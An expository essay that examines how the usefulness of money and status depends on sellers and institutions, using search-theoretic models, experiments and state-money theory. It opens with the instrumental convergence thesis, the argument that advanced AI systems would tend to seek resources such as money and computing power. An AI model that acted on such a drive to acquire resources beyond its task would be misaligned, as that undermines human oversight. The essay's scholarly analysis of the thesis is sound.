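# How the General Usefulness of Money and Status Depends on Social Institutions

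## What does it mean for a resource to be useful for almost any goal?

Money and status help people with almost anything they might want to do. Someone who hopes to study birds or win an election will usually benefit from having money, and also from having a good reputation. Philosophers and computer scientists who write about goal-directed behaviour, in machines as well as in people, often use money as the obvious example of a means that serves nearly any end. But money and status work through what other people do in response to them. A person alone on an island could still eat food, but could at best use a banknote to help light a fire, and would get no use from a knighthood.

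A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and a *means* is something it wants because it leads to something else. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about results, such as a person, a firm, or perhaps a computer program. The same thing can be both a final goal and a means, as money is for a miser, but an agent can want a means without valuing it for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference article, illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on a plane has a ticket, but it would be a mistake to infer that passengers have a special drive to buy tickets. Passengers with different destinations all buy tickets because they want to get somewhere else.

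### The instrumental convergence thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted this tendency. He called such tendencies "drives". The resources he had in mind were mostly physical. In the accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) named space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), saying that having more of these helps with almost all goals.

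Omohundro's running example is a robot that values nothing except winning games of chess. The robot has a reason to want more computing power, since its algorithms run on it. It also has a reason to want money. Omohundro (2013) writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* that the robot would benefit from money for buying chess books and hiring chess tutors. In an earlier article on his website, Self-Aware Systems, the robot first discovers that money buys books, computing time or electricity, and only then sets about getting some. The robot needs electricity because of how its circuits work, but it needs money because booksellers, tutors and power companies accept it. A robot that had never met any of them would find no use for money.

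In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the general idea *instrumental convergence* and gave it its standard wording. He argues that some means would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

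The definition covers both a range of goals and a range of situations, but the second is easy to overlook. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes three later statements of the thesis, two of which mention only the variety of goals. A means can be useful across one range but not the other. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that filing a tax return may be a fairly convergent goal for people in contemporary societies, because it averts trouble that would interfere with much else they want. The ornithologist and the politician both have reason to file, but neither would in a country without an income tax. Filing is useful for a wide range of goals but only a narrow range of situations, because its usefulness depends on an institution.

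Bostrom also insists on judging a technology within a particular social context. Mechanised looms, for example, made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers still had good reasons to oppose them. He writes that the value of a resource depends on its possible uses, which depend on the available technology. He thinks that with mature technology, time, space, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal. He does not include money in that list, and he observes that people accumulate much of their wealth for social reasons, to gain status, mates, friends and influence.

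Arbital qualifies the convergence thesis in two ways. First, the thesis is about most goals by default, so unusual goals can be exceptions. Someone who wants to make paperclips without using superconductors, for example, will not want superconductors. Second, the more specific a strategy is, the more likely it is that another strategy beats it. It is easy to find a better strategy than "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", but hard to improve on "acquire resources". Earning money is a strategy of intermediate specificity, and it is an excellent way to get resources wherever the people who hold them will sell.

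A resource can also be useful without being worth pursuing. A $20,000 plane ticket will get a traveller to San Francisco, but so will a $400 one. An agent deciding whether to seek money has to consider what it would have to give up, and whether seeking the money would damage other things it cares about. This is why Thorstad, who has plenty of uses for money, would not rob a bank to get it. General usefulness concerns only how much the resource would help an agent that had it.

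### Measuring usefulness without knowing the goal

Measuring how useful something is for "almost any goal" requires a way of counting goals. In an early formal account, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, with "money is power" as an everyday illustration. It measures power, roughly, by averaging how well an agent could do by each of many possible goals from its current position. The paper uses a reinforcement learning setting, in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), uses a more general framework that assumes less about what the agent wants.

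Begin with a list of outcomes, the ways things could finally turn out. A *lottery* assigns a probability to each outcome, for instance a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. Every plan an agent could follow from its present position leads to some lottery, and Tarsney identifies the position with the whole set of lotteries within the agent's reach. One can think of it as a menu. The agent's final goals go into a *utility function* u, which gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. If a lottery gives A, B and C the probabilities p, q and r, its expected utility is

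p × u(A) + q × u(B) + r × u(C),

and the agent picks the lottery on the menu for which this sum is largest.

The utility function describes everything the agent wants, and the menu lists the options available to it. If a shop closes or a law changes, the menu changes but the utility function stays the same.

An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can treat its utility function as a random draw. Tarsney places three conditions on the draw. It must favour no outcome over any other, it must not exclude any region of possible utility functions, and it must have zero probability of producing an agent indifferent between all outcomes. He then asks which of two positions a random agent would choose, assuming it tosses a coin when indifferent. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one, *strictly* convergent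 if it is always more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses it with probability 1. Each of these must hold for every way of drawing goals that meets the three conditions.

The simplest ranking counts one position as more powerful than another if its menu contains everything on the other menu and something more. Tarsney proves that power in this sense is strictly convergent. The larger menu can never be worse, since it still includes the old lotteries, and for some utility functions a new lottery beats all the old ones. He also defines a more demanding ranking, on which the larger menu must extend the smaller one in every direction, so that from any old lottery the agent can shift a little probability towards whichever outcome it likes better. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains from that, so convergence is absolute. He suggests that money, energy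 and computing power might have this effect, though he concedes that the claim is heavily idealised. He also proves that no such ranking can compare every pair of positions.

A resource is *generally useful* in a given environment to the degree that an agent can achieve randomly drawn goals more fully from its menu with the resource than from its menu without it. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that determines what its actions achieve, including technology, other agents and institutions, and it stays the same in both cases.

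### The same coins in three towns

Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and an agent without money can reach only A. It then receives enough coins to buy B or C, but not both. It does not care about the coins themselves, and it can still keep them and settle for A. Tarsney's conditions allow ties between outcomes, so to get definite numbers, assume that the three utilities are drawn independently, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the probability of a tie zero.

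| Who accepts the coins | Outcomes within reach | Share of goals that benefit | Average gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers of B and C | A, B, C | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Seller of B only | A, B | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Nobody | A | 0 | 0 |

The shares follow from symmetry, because when three outcomes are in reach, each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. The favourite is A one time in three, and the agent could have had A without money. The other two times, the coins buy something better. If only B is for sale, the agent prefers B to A half the time. The gain in the last column is the average size of the best draw minus the 1/2 that the agent could expect without money. That average is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

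An agent with randomly drawn goals would accept a free purse of coins with probability 5/6 in the first town, 3/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third. The coins are physically identical in all three towns, as are the agent and the method of drawing its goals. The purse goes from helping most goals to helping none only because the sellers behave differently.

Even in the first town, the coins are not absolutely convergent, because they don't help agents who like A best. To help every agent, money would have to improve the odds of whatever the agent preferred. Suppose an agent faces an even three-way gamble between A, B and C, and can pay to add a few percentage points to the chance of any one of them. That agent gains whatever its preferences, unless it is indifferent among the three. But this requires somebody to sell better odds on all three outcomes, which is more than weaker forms of convergence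 require of the environment.

Counting the goals that a resource helps with can also mislead, because the count leaves out how much it helps. Suppose only B is for sale, its seller accepts the coins with probability p, and the agent is left with A if the seller refuses. Half of all goals benefit whenever p is above zero, but the average gain is p/6. If p is 0.01, the coins still help with half of all goals, but they help each one very little. The share of goals helped and the size of the help therefore need separate figures, and sellers' willingness to trade affects both.

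### Money, status and institutions

That willingness usually depends on an *institution*, a stable set of rules or norms together with the expectations and sanctions that keep people following them. Contract law and queueing are both institutions.

*Money* here means a medium of exchange, something people accept in trade because they can pass it on, not because they want to use it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that money is a kind of guarantee that we can make an exchange later, even if we want nothing now. He also held that money gets its value from law, not nature, and that we can change it and make it useless.

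Money is *fungible* in two senses. Any unit can replace any other of the same kind, and the holder can spend it on many different things. Meal vouchers are fungible only in the first sense because they buy only meals, much as the coins in the second town buy only B. General usefulness depends on the second sense, and examining a coin can't show whether it is fungible in that sense.

*Status* is a person's rank in the regard of others, which brings deference, influence or better access to goods and partners. The arithmetic of the three towns also applies to status if B is a hearing from a minister and C is a loan without security. A respected name secures these only where ministers and lenders give weight to that kind of respect. Status may depend on other people even more than money does, because a coin that nobody accepts is still a piece of metal, while rank that nobody recognises is hard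 to describe as rank at all.

Other resources also depend on the environment for their usefulness. Coal is not much use to someone without a hearth or a furnace, and Bostrom's physical resources serve almost any goal only once the technology exists to convert them. But money and status depend on other people, such as sellers, who can refuse a coin, whereas a furnace burns coal for whoever loads it. How much of the usefulness of money and status comes from the people and institutions around the holder, and how much survives when those change, helps determine whether they satisfy both halves of Bostrom's definition or, like the tax return, only the half about goals.

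## Why does anyone accept money that has no use of its own?

A banknote that is *fiat money* has no use of its own, and nobody promises to convert it into anything useful. A shopkeeper accepts it for a loaf of bread because other people will probably accept it later, and they accept it for the same reason. This reasoning is circular, but it can still be consistent. Economists can calculate how many other people have to accept the money before it makes sense for one more person to do so.

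### The missing double coincidence of wants

Suppose an ornithologist needs a telescope repaired and can offer only surveys of local birds in return. An optician could do the repair but doesn't want the surveys. Barter would require what the economist William Stanley Jevons called a *double coincidence of wants*, in which each person has what the other wants. Such coincidences are rare among specialists. If one stranger in twenty makes something you want, one in twenty wants what you make, and the two facts are unrelated, only one meeting in 400 allows a direct swap.

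With money, the ornithologist can sell a survey to a landowner who wants one and pay the optician with the proceeds. In each trade, only one person has to want what the other produces. This explains why it would be convenient if opticians took money, but not why any particular optician should work for a piece of paper.

In *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (1993), Kiyotaki and Wright modeled the decision to accept money that has no use of its own. In a 2000 primer, *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, Rupert, Schindler and colleagues present a version in which sellers must give something up to produce the goods they exchange for money.

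The model contains a very large number of people who live forever. Each person can make one kind of good and wants some of the goods that others make, but never their own. Goods spoil at once, so nobody can store one and use it as money. Some people start with one unit of money each. Nobody can hold more than one unit, and a person holding money cannot produce anything until they have spent it. People meet in pairs at random, decide whether to trade, and part. Nobody knows what anyone else has done.

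| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| u | Utility from consuming a good one wants | 1 |
| c | Cost of producing a good | 0.2 |
| α | Rate at which a person meets others | αx = 1 |
| x | Chance that a random stranger makes something one wants | αx = 1 |
| y | Chance that a stranger who makes something one wants also wants what one makes | 0.05 |
| M | Share of people holding money | 0.5 |
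| r | Discount rate, or how fast future utility loses weight | 0.05 |
| π | Acceptance probability: the chance that a trader who has what one wants will take money for it | Varies |
| V₁, V₀ | Expected lifetime utility, discounted at r, of a person with money and a person without | Follow from the rest |

Only the product αx matters, so Rupert and colleagues choose the unit of time that makes it equal to 1. A person therefore meets, on average, one maker of a good they want per unit of time.

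### What a coin is worth to its holder

Someone holding money can gain only by spending it. They have to meet a person who makes the right good, which happens at rate αx. That person must have no money, or they could not produce (probability 1 − M), and must be willing to take some (probability π). The holder then enjoys the good, worth u, and carries on without money, swapping V₁ for V₀. This gives

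rV₁ = αx(1 − M)π(u + V₀ − V₁).

The left side, rV₁, is the interest a bank would pay on a sum V₁ at rate r. Here the income comes from purchases, so the right side is the rate of purchases times the gain from each one.

Someone without money has two ways to gain. They can barter, which requires a double coincidence and a partner who also has no money, and which brings u − c. Or they can sell to someone who has money, paying the cost c and moving from V₀ to V₁. Everyone behaves alike in the model, so π is also the probability that this person accepts:

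rV₀ = αxy(1 − M)(u − c) + αxMπ(V₁ − V₀ − c).

Taking money raises a seller's prospects by V₁ − V₀ and costs c. It therefore pays when V₁ − V₀ is at least c. To find out when that is, set αx = 1 and subtract the second equation from the first:

(r + π)(V₁ − V₀) = π[(1 − M)u + Mc] − y(1 − M)(u − c).

If V₁ − V₀ is at least c, the right side must be at least (r + π)c. Moving πc across and collecting terms leaves

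(π − y)(1 − M)(u − c) ≥ rc,

so a seller does well to accept money whenever

π ≥ y + rc / [(1 − M)(u − c)].

With the numbers in the example, the second term is 0.01/0.4 = 0.025, and the threshold is 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. A seller should take the money if at least 7.5% of the people they will want to buy from would take it too.

The first term, y, arises because a person holding money cannot produce and so misses chances to barter. In Kiyotaki and Wright's original model, production takes no effort, so y is the whole threshold and money has to be as easy to pass on as a good. The second term compensates the seller for producing now and getting something in return only later. It grows when people are impatient, when production takes a lot of effort, or when so many people hold money that few are left to sell anything. Rupert and colleagues also work out a version in which people with money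 can still barter. With the same numbers, the threshold falls to about 0.026.

The equations also give the value of each position. The middle rows below assume that the acceptance probability stays where it is.

| Acceptance probability | With money (V₁) | Without money (V₀) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.075 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.45 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 4.48 | 3.92 | 0.55 |

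A person holding a unit of money can expect a lifetime utility of about 4.48 if everybody accepts money and zero if nobody does. Most of the 4.48 comes from living among people who accept money, since even a person without any can expect 3.92 there. Holding the unit adds only 0.55 (calculated from unrounded figures), because a person without one can soon earn one.

People in the model want different things, and the coin is equally useful to all of them. How useful it is depends on whether sellers will take it, as with the coins in the three towns.

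### Three equilibria, one of them universal refusal

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody can gain by changing what they do while everyone else carries on as before. People who hold fiat money always want to spend it when they can, so the only decision to analyse is whether to accept it. The example has three equilibria.

If everybody accepts, π is 1, well above 0.075, and each seller is right to accept. If nobody accepts, π is 0, and each seller is right to refuse. If sellers accept with a probability of exactly 0.075, each is indifferent, so they have no reason to change either. This last case is unstable, because if acceptance rises a little above 7.5%, accepting becomes the better choice for everyone, and if it falls a little below, refusing does.

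Universal refusal is an equilibrium for any fiat money, whatever values the model uses. The threshold is always above zero, because production has a cost and people prefer to have things sooner. If nobody else takes the coin, a seller who takes it gives up 0.2 and the chance to barter for an object they can never spend. This holds however well off everyone would be if they all accepted, because no single seller can make the others accept.

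Universal acceptance also requires that the threshold not exceed 1, so people have to be reasonably patient and money can't be too plentiful. The example easily meets this condition. Acceptance could survive even if 98% of people held money, though few of them would find anyone to buy from.

Now suppose that holding the coin brings a benefit of γ per unit of time, perhaps because people can wear it. With the example's numbers, Rupert and colleagues' general result implies that universal refusal stops being an equilibrium once γ exceeds 0.03, because a seller would then want the coin even if nobody else did. For γ between 0.03 and 0.07, in the only steady equilibrium, everybody accepts the coin and spends it. Above 0.47, people would rather keep the coin than spend it, so it stops circulating. A coin that is a burden to hold, with γ as low as −0.37, could still circulate, but it might not.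 Kiyotaki (1992) makes the general point in *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange* that convention matters more than the qualities of the object, but people won't accept an object that is especially burdensome to hold.

So a small use can rule out the worst outcome, even if it accounts for very little of the coin's value in trade. A large buyer who always takes the coin, such as a government collecting taxes, could also rule it out.

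The equations describe steady states but don't show how a society moves from one to another. Bonetto and Iacopetta (2019), in *A dynamic analysis of Nash equilibria in search models with fiat money*, calculate paths for a related model with several goods. They find that an economy moving toward full acceptance of money can pass through a period in which only some people prefer money to goods. They also repeat a textbook example of the reverse, in which some people in Moscow preferred cigarettes to roubles in the late 1980s, as the Soviet Union was breaking up.

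### Money in place of a public record

A shortage of double coincidences does not by itself make money necessary. Everyone could follow the rule "produce for anyone who wants your good" and rely on others to do the same. With the example's numbers, this rule gives an average lifetime utility of 16, compared with 4.2 when everybody accepts money and 0.8 when people can only barter. Money does worse than the rule because a trade fails when the buyer has no coin or the seller already has one.

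People who could bind themselves to the rule would have no use for coins. Without binding promises, the rule can still survive if everyone's past conduct is public, because the others can threaten to go back to barter as soon as anyone refuses to produce. Rupert and colleagues show that this threat works if people are patient enough, and in the example they are far more patient than they need to be. Money is useful only when people cannot commit themselves and cannot see what strangers have done. A coin is then a rough substitute for a record, because a person who has one has usually done something for somebody.

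Money can therefore lose its usefulness either because people stop accepting it or because they find a better way to keep track of who has contributed what.

### Do people accept worthless tokens?

Experimenters have tested these ideas by putting students into small artificial economies. The earliest test described here involved goods that people might use as money, but no fiat money. *Learning to Speculate* (Duffy 2000) describes the set-up, which follows Kiyotaki and Wright's 1989 model. There are three goods and three types of player. Type 1 wants good 1 and makes good 2, type 2 wants good 2 and makes good 3, and type 3 wants good 3 and makes good 1, so no two types each make what the other wants. Each player can store one item at a time and pays a storage cost for it, lowest for good 1 and highest for good 3. In every round the computer pairs players at random, and they may swap what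 they hold.

When a type 1 player who has good 2 is offered good 3, the player's choice shows whether they will accept a good they don't want for its own use. Good 3 has a higher storage cost than good 2, but type 3 players want it, and they make good 1. In theory, the type 1 player does better by taking good 3 as a form of money if the extra storage cost is less than about 14% of the discounted utility of getting good 1. Duffy calls this a speculative trade, while a "fundamental" player prefers whichever good has the lower storage cost.

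*Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange* (Ochs and Duffy, 1999) reports that players in sessions of 18 or 24 people strongly tended to follow the fundamental strategy, even where speculation would have earned them more. They went mainly by what had worked for them in the past. Artificial learners in several simulations also had trouble learning to speculate. This matters for fiat money because the only reason to accept it is what other people will do later. Someone who judges an object by its storage cost and their own past results could easily overlook that.

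Duffy and Ochs (2002), in *Intrinsically Worthless Objects as Media of Exchange*, then added a token with no use of its own. The theory allowed equilibria in which the token circulated and others in which it did not. Players nearly always offered to take the token when doing so reduced their storage costs, though they often refused other trades that the theory predicted. Their willingness to take the token is weaker evidence for trust in money than it seems, because a token that saves storage costs has an advantage over goods even before anyone thinks about passing it on.

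Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013) removed that advantage in *Money and trust among strangers*. At Purdue University, 448 undergraduates took part in ten sessions, half with tokens and half without, and earned an average of $27.28 for about two and a half hours. In each round, the computer paired players anonymously, one as producer and the other as consumer. If the producer helped, the producer received 2 points instead of 8, and the consumer received 20 instead of 8. Roles changed at random, as did partners in groups of more than two, and interactions had no fixed end.

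Full cooperation was possible in theory without tokens. Players could see how much their group was cooperating, so they could tacitly agree to help everyone until somebody refused and then stop for good. In the other sessions, players also had tokens that they could not redeem and could only hand over to other players. A producer could help unconditionally, refuse, or offer to help in return for a token. *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports the rates at which producers helped.

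| Group size | Without tokens | With tokens, where the consumer had one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

Without tokens, help became much rarer as groups grew, even though the payoffs and the quality of the information were the same for every group size. When tokens were available, the rate of help stayed at around half. Producers began to demand tokens for help, and consumers began to pay them, without being told to. Pairs, however, did better without tokens. Two people who keep meeting can return each other's favours directly, which fits the idea that money makes up for a missing record of past favours.

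The right-hand column makes the tokens look more effective than they were, because it leaves out encounters in which the consumer had none. In groups of four, these made up 39.5% of all encounters. Only 13.9% of producers helped a consumer who had no token, compared with 45.6% in the sessions without tokens. If that 13.9% also holds for groups of four alone, producers in those groups helped in about 39% of all encounters, fewer than without tokens. A consumer who had a token was still more likely to get help from a stranger than a consumer in the sessions without tokens.

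The students may have accepted tokens simply out of habit, because they use money in shops. Bigoni and colleagues tested this by making tokens too plentiful. Each player in a group of eight began with five tokens, which gave the group ten times its usual supply. Players could then pay for help for longer than they could expect the game to last, so they had little reason to earn more. In theory, monetary trade could survive only if the chance of a further round was above about 79%, and the actual chance was 75%. By the last of the five games, players exchanged help for a token in 13.7% of the encounters where this was possible, compared with 74.0% under the normal supply. Overall cooperation was 47.1% without tokens, 71.9% with the normal supply and 14.6% with too many.

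The treatment included only 48 students in two sessions, but the gap is very large. Habit alone evidently did not keep the tokens in use. When the tokens failed, gift-giving ended up far below the level in groups without tokens.

Whether tokens are useful to a group also seems to depend on what the group is used to. Duffy and Puzzello (2013), in *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, used a different model in which some patterns of gift exchange would have left everyone better off than money did. Their players chose money anyway, and did better with it than other groups did without it. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Essentiality and Neutrality of Money*, Duffy and Puzzello found that tokens improved welfare only when an economy had them from the start. Introducing them as a surprise, after players had traded for some time without them, brought no improvement.

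### Collective acceptance or incentives?

Philosophers have argued about what kind of fact it is that a piece of paper is money. The best-known account is John Searle's, in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Searle distinguishes brute facts, such as the height of a mountain, from institutional facts, which exist only because people accept them. A banknote can pay for things because a community collectively gives it that function, not because of its physical make-up. The community does so under a rule of the form "X counts as Y in C", such as "this paper counts as money in this country". Searle holds that the acceptance involved is an attitude *we* hold together, and that institutional facts cannot be reduced to facts about paper and individual behaviour.

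Smit, Buekens and du Plessis argue in *What is Money?* that ordinary incentives are enough to explain why people accept such money. In their example, Alex, Bob and Carol live on an island where they barter and nobody smokes. Alex announces that he will always take cigarettes in payment, and makes a fine cigarette case to show that he means it. Bob and Carol now have a reason to take cigarettes from each other, since they can spend them with Alex. That makes cigarettes more useful to Alex too, so the practice reinforces itself. Nobody has formed a joint intention or declared that cigarettes count as anything. In place of Searle's formula, *What is Money?* suggests that an institutional object is one that people have incentives to treat in a certain way. Money, roughly, is something people have an incentive to acquire in order to exchange it.

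The search model supports Smit and colleagues in one respect, because its sellers reason only about their own costs and gains. But it also shows that they sometimes overstate how easily money arises. They write that money would result from any non-zero probability that somebody will give goods for the cigarettes. That can't be right in general if accepting cigarettes costs anything. In the example, acceptance has to reach 7.5% first. On an island of three, Alex's promise is enough, because he is one of Bob's two possible trading partners. In a town of a thousand, about 75 sellers would have to make the same promise. Elsewhere in the paper, Smit and colleagues do include a tipping point, which is the more accurate version of their claim.

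An account based only on incentives faces a further difficulty. Everyone accepting a coin and everyone refusing it can both be equilibria, with exactly the same tastes, costs and coins. People's expectations of each other give them an incentive to accept in one case and refuse in the other. *Cigarettes, Dollars and Bitcoins*, by Smit, Buekens and du Plessis, makes coordination part of the definition of money, because people acquire money on the grounds that trading is cheaper when everybody acquires the same thing. This requires less than Searle's "we", since each person can hold the expectation separately. But it is still a fact about the group, and neither the coin nor any one person's wishes can explain it.

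*Rules, Incentivization and the Ontology of Human Society* (Guzmán and Frasser, 2017) defends Searle's view that rules don't reduce to incentives, but grants that the two views seem equally good at describing how institutions work. The experiments don't settle the matter either, although the failure of the surplus tokens is easier to explain with incentives. Those players had the same kind of token as the others, and presumably the same idea of what money is, but they had no reason to earn more of it.

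The two views have different implications for how fragile money's usefulness is. If it rests on a shared attitude, private doubts do no harm as long as the community's acceptance continues, but nothing else supports the money if that acceptance ends. If it rests on incentives, a trader who gives up money while the neighbours keep using it loses wealth and has to search harder for every trade. Smit and colleagues conclude that a currency can outlive whatever first made people want it, even a ruler's threat to punish anyone who failed to hand some over. The incentives have to change a great deal before people abandon it. Smit and colleagues mention Argentina, where by 2001 a fiscal crisis and the collapse of the currency had led cities, local governments and even a shopping centre to issue more than a dozen new kinds of money.

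The threshold in the search model fits this mix of resilience and fragility. In the example, even if acceptance fell from 100% to 10%, a seller who expected it to stay there would still do better to take the coin, so a small scare should pass. But if sellers come to expect that fewer than 7.5% of others will accept the coin, they all have reason to refuse it at once, even though the coin, the goods and people's tastes haven't changed.

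### More than a medium of exchange

Many sociologists think it is a mistake to start from money as a medium of exchange. Ferraciolli and Araújo (2025), in *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money*, criticize models in the Kiyotaki-Wright tradition for treating "medium of exchange" and "money" as the same thing. They draw on the sociologist Geoffrey Ingham, who sees money as a structure of social relations made up of promises to pay. For Ingham, its essential functions are to provide a unit for reckoning debts and prices and a means of settling debts. Georg Simmel had called money a claim upon society much earlier. The economic historian Karl Polanyi pointed out that Soviet-style planned economies also needed a standard unit of value, even though markets were not prominent in them.

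Part of this complaint concerns history. The search model starts from barter, so it can be read as a story about how money began. Bigoni and colleagues, who are economists, say that anthropological evidence for that story is hard to find. They add that monetary theory doesn't really need the story, since what matters is the difficulty of knowing who owes what to whom. On that point the economists are closer to Ingham than the complaint suggests. The model's explanation of why a seller takes a coin today doesn't depend on what happened in ancient markets.

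If money is also a unit of account and a way to settle debts, the acceptance probability captures only part of its usefulness. That usefulness then depends on more institutions than the search model contains, including credit networks and courts. Trouble in any of them can make money less useful, but they can also keep it useful when sellers refuse it. If the law obliges lenders to accept notes, a borrower who owes £100 can still clear the debt with £100 in notes after every shop has stopped taking them.

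## How much does money's usefulness depend on the state?

A state can support money by requiring lenders to accept notes and by accepting them itself for taxes and for anything it sells. It can also limit the number of notes, partly by preventing forgery. And it can enforce the property rights and contracts that money buys, since few people would pay much for a house if the seller could take it back.

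Most governments provide all of these supports at once, so everyday experience can't show which ones money needs. Better evidence comes from places where a war, a collapse or a change of policy removed some of them.

### Menger and Knapp

In an essay published in English in 1892, the Austrian economist Carl Menger argued that money grew out of trade. Goods differ in how easily their owners can sell them at the going price whenever they choose, a property Menger called *saleableness*. If weavers usually accept silver, someone who has a plough and wants cloth benefits from trading the plough for silver first. Every trader who does this makes silver a little easier to sell, and others copy the traders who profit. Eventually everyone accepts silver without anyone having planned it.

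Menger concluded that money is in its origin "a social, and not a state institution". But he also held, as Dalziel notes in *Money*, that state recognition and regulation had perfected money, much as statutes had perfected customary rights.

The German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp took the other side in *The State Theory of Money* (1905). He called money a "creature of law" and denied that its validity came from the metal in it (Ehnts 2019, *Knapp's State Theory of Money and its reception in German academic discourse*). For Knapp, a state's money is whatever its own pay offices accept, so a ruler could not turn paper into money merely by ordering people to take it. If the pay offices accept notes, people who owe the state taxes can pay with them, whatever the notes are made of.

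Ludwig von Mises, a later economist in Menger's tradition, rejected the idea. In *The Theory of Money and Credit*, he argued that decrees about money had failed because governments have limited power in a market economy, not because their power stopped at the border. He thought such decrees could work only if the state also organised production and distribution.

Menger's account works well for silver, which some people want for its own sake, but less well for paper. The first person to accept an otherwise useless note needs a reason to expect that someone else will accept it too. Knapp supplies a reason, which is that anyone who owes taxes can use the note to pay them. But a state that collected one tax from one village would hardly make its notes acceptable everywhere, and Knapp's principle does not determine how much the state has to buy and collect for its notes to be generally accepted.

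### How large does the state have to be?

The search model gives an answer if we simplify a little. Suppose that a fixed share g of traders always take money, whatever anyone else does. Call this block the government, though a temple or a very large company would do as well. The remaining traders are private, and each accepts money with probability p. The acceptance probability is then

π = g + (1 − g)p.

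If every private trader refuses money, p is 0 and π equals g. In the earlier example, a seller does well to accept money whenever π is at least 0.075. So if the government makes up more than 7.5% of traders, a private seller will accept money even when they expect all the other private sellers to refuse it, and universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium. The unstable equilibrium at 7.5% disappears too, because π can't fall that low, leaving only universal acceptance. If g is 5%, refusal is still an equilibrium, but the private sellers would shift to accepting money once slightly more than 2.6% of them took it.

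This simplification treats the government's members as ordinary traders in every other way, and it assumes that the usual half of them are holding money at any time. That assumption would fail if the government collected notes and never spent them. Nobody in the model can sell while holding money, so the government's members would all end up holding money and be unable to sell to anyone who wanted to spend it. The share that has to exceed the threshold is therefore the share of *available sellers* who will take the money.

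Li and Wright's *Government transaction policy, media of exchange, and prices* (1998) also treats the government as a group of traders who follow fixed rules about what to accept and at what price. The effect of those rules depends on the size of the government, the properties of the money, and how well barter or foreign currency would work instead.

It is harder for a government to drive out a rival money than to get its own into use. In the simplified example, a government that always refused a currency would have to make up more than 92.5% of sellers before the others lost their reason to accept it from one another. An official currency that everybody accepts makes the task easier, because people can trade with that instead. But Hendrickson, Hogan and Luther, in *The Political Economy of Bitcoin*, find that refusal works only if the government controls a large enough part of the economy.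 In their model, traders can choose whom to meet, and if some prefer bitcoin and avoid people who hold the official currency, there may be no government large enough to stop them.

Policies that make a government's money the only one in use do not always leave people better off. Aiyagari and Wallace, in *Government Transaction Policy, the Medium of Exchange, and Welfare* (1995), find that such policies rule out a bad outcome in which nobody uses money, but also one in which people use money and are better off than under the policy.

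### Decrees, taxes and the printing press

Ritter (1994) opens *The Transition From Barter to Fiat Money* with the Mongol rulers of Persia, who decided in the late thirteenth century to introduce paper money after seeing it work in China. Technical advisers came from Peking, and the rulers set up an elaborate organisation, but the Persians refused to believe that the notes were worth anything. Ritter adds that governments have often passed laws to make people use debased or inflated money, and that these laws have usually failed in the short run and always in the long run.

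A legal tender law rarely fixes prices, so a tailor who has to take notes can ask for more of them. Starr (2015), in *Government-Endorsed Fiat Money*, calls legal tender status essentially meaningless unless somebody guarantees the price at which the money is accepted. A government gives that guarantee when it accepts notes for taxes at a fixed rate.

Starr's model shows how the guarantee could spread from tax offices to the rest of the economy. In the model, each pair of goods has its own trading post, so 100 goods would need 4,950 posts. If people traded each good only for money, 100 posts would be enough. No two people each have exactly what the other wants. The government sells tax receipts for its own notes, one for one, and people want the receipts to avoid conflict with the tax authorities.

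Trading posts charge enough to cover the cost of handling goods, while notes cost nothing to handle. If the handling cost is 5%, someone who sells 100 units of one good for notes and spends the notes on another good ends up with 95 units. Direct barter would yield about 90, because the post would charge for handling both goods. All trade therefore moves to the posts that deal in notes, even without a legal tender law.

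In a second version, trading posts become cheaper to run as they get busier, and the government's notes have no automatic advantage. Any good that enough people trade could become the common money. Starr expects the notes to take that role because a government that buys and taxes on a large scale brings heavy trade to the posts that handle them.

The weak point in Starr's argument is the assumption that one note always buys one tax receipt. A government short of funds can print more notes, and as prices rise it will usually raise tax bills too. A promise to accept notes for taxes gives them a stable value only if someone also limits their number.

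Ritter's model deals with that limit. If anyone may issue money, traders who find a good they want and cannot barter for it gain by handing over a freshly made note. Everyone would do the same, and notes would multiply until hardly anyone had goods to sell. People foresee this, so they refuse the notes from the start. A government can issue notes that people accept, but only if it is large and patient. A large government does so much of the economy's trading that it bears part of the damage from printing too much, and a patient one cares about that damage. A small or desperate government has no such reason to hold back, so its notes are worthless from the beginning.

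### Notes that outlived their issuer

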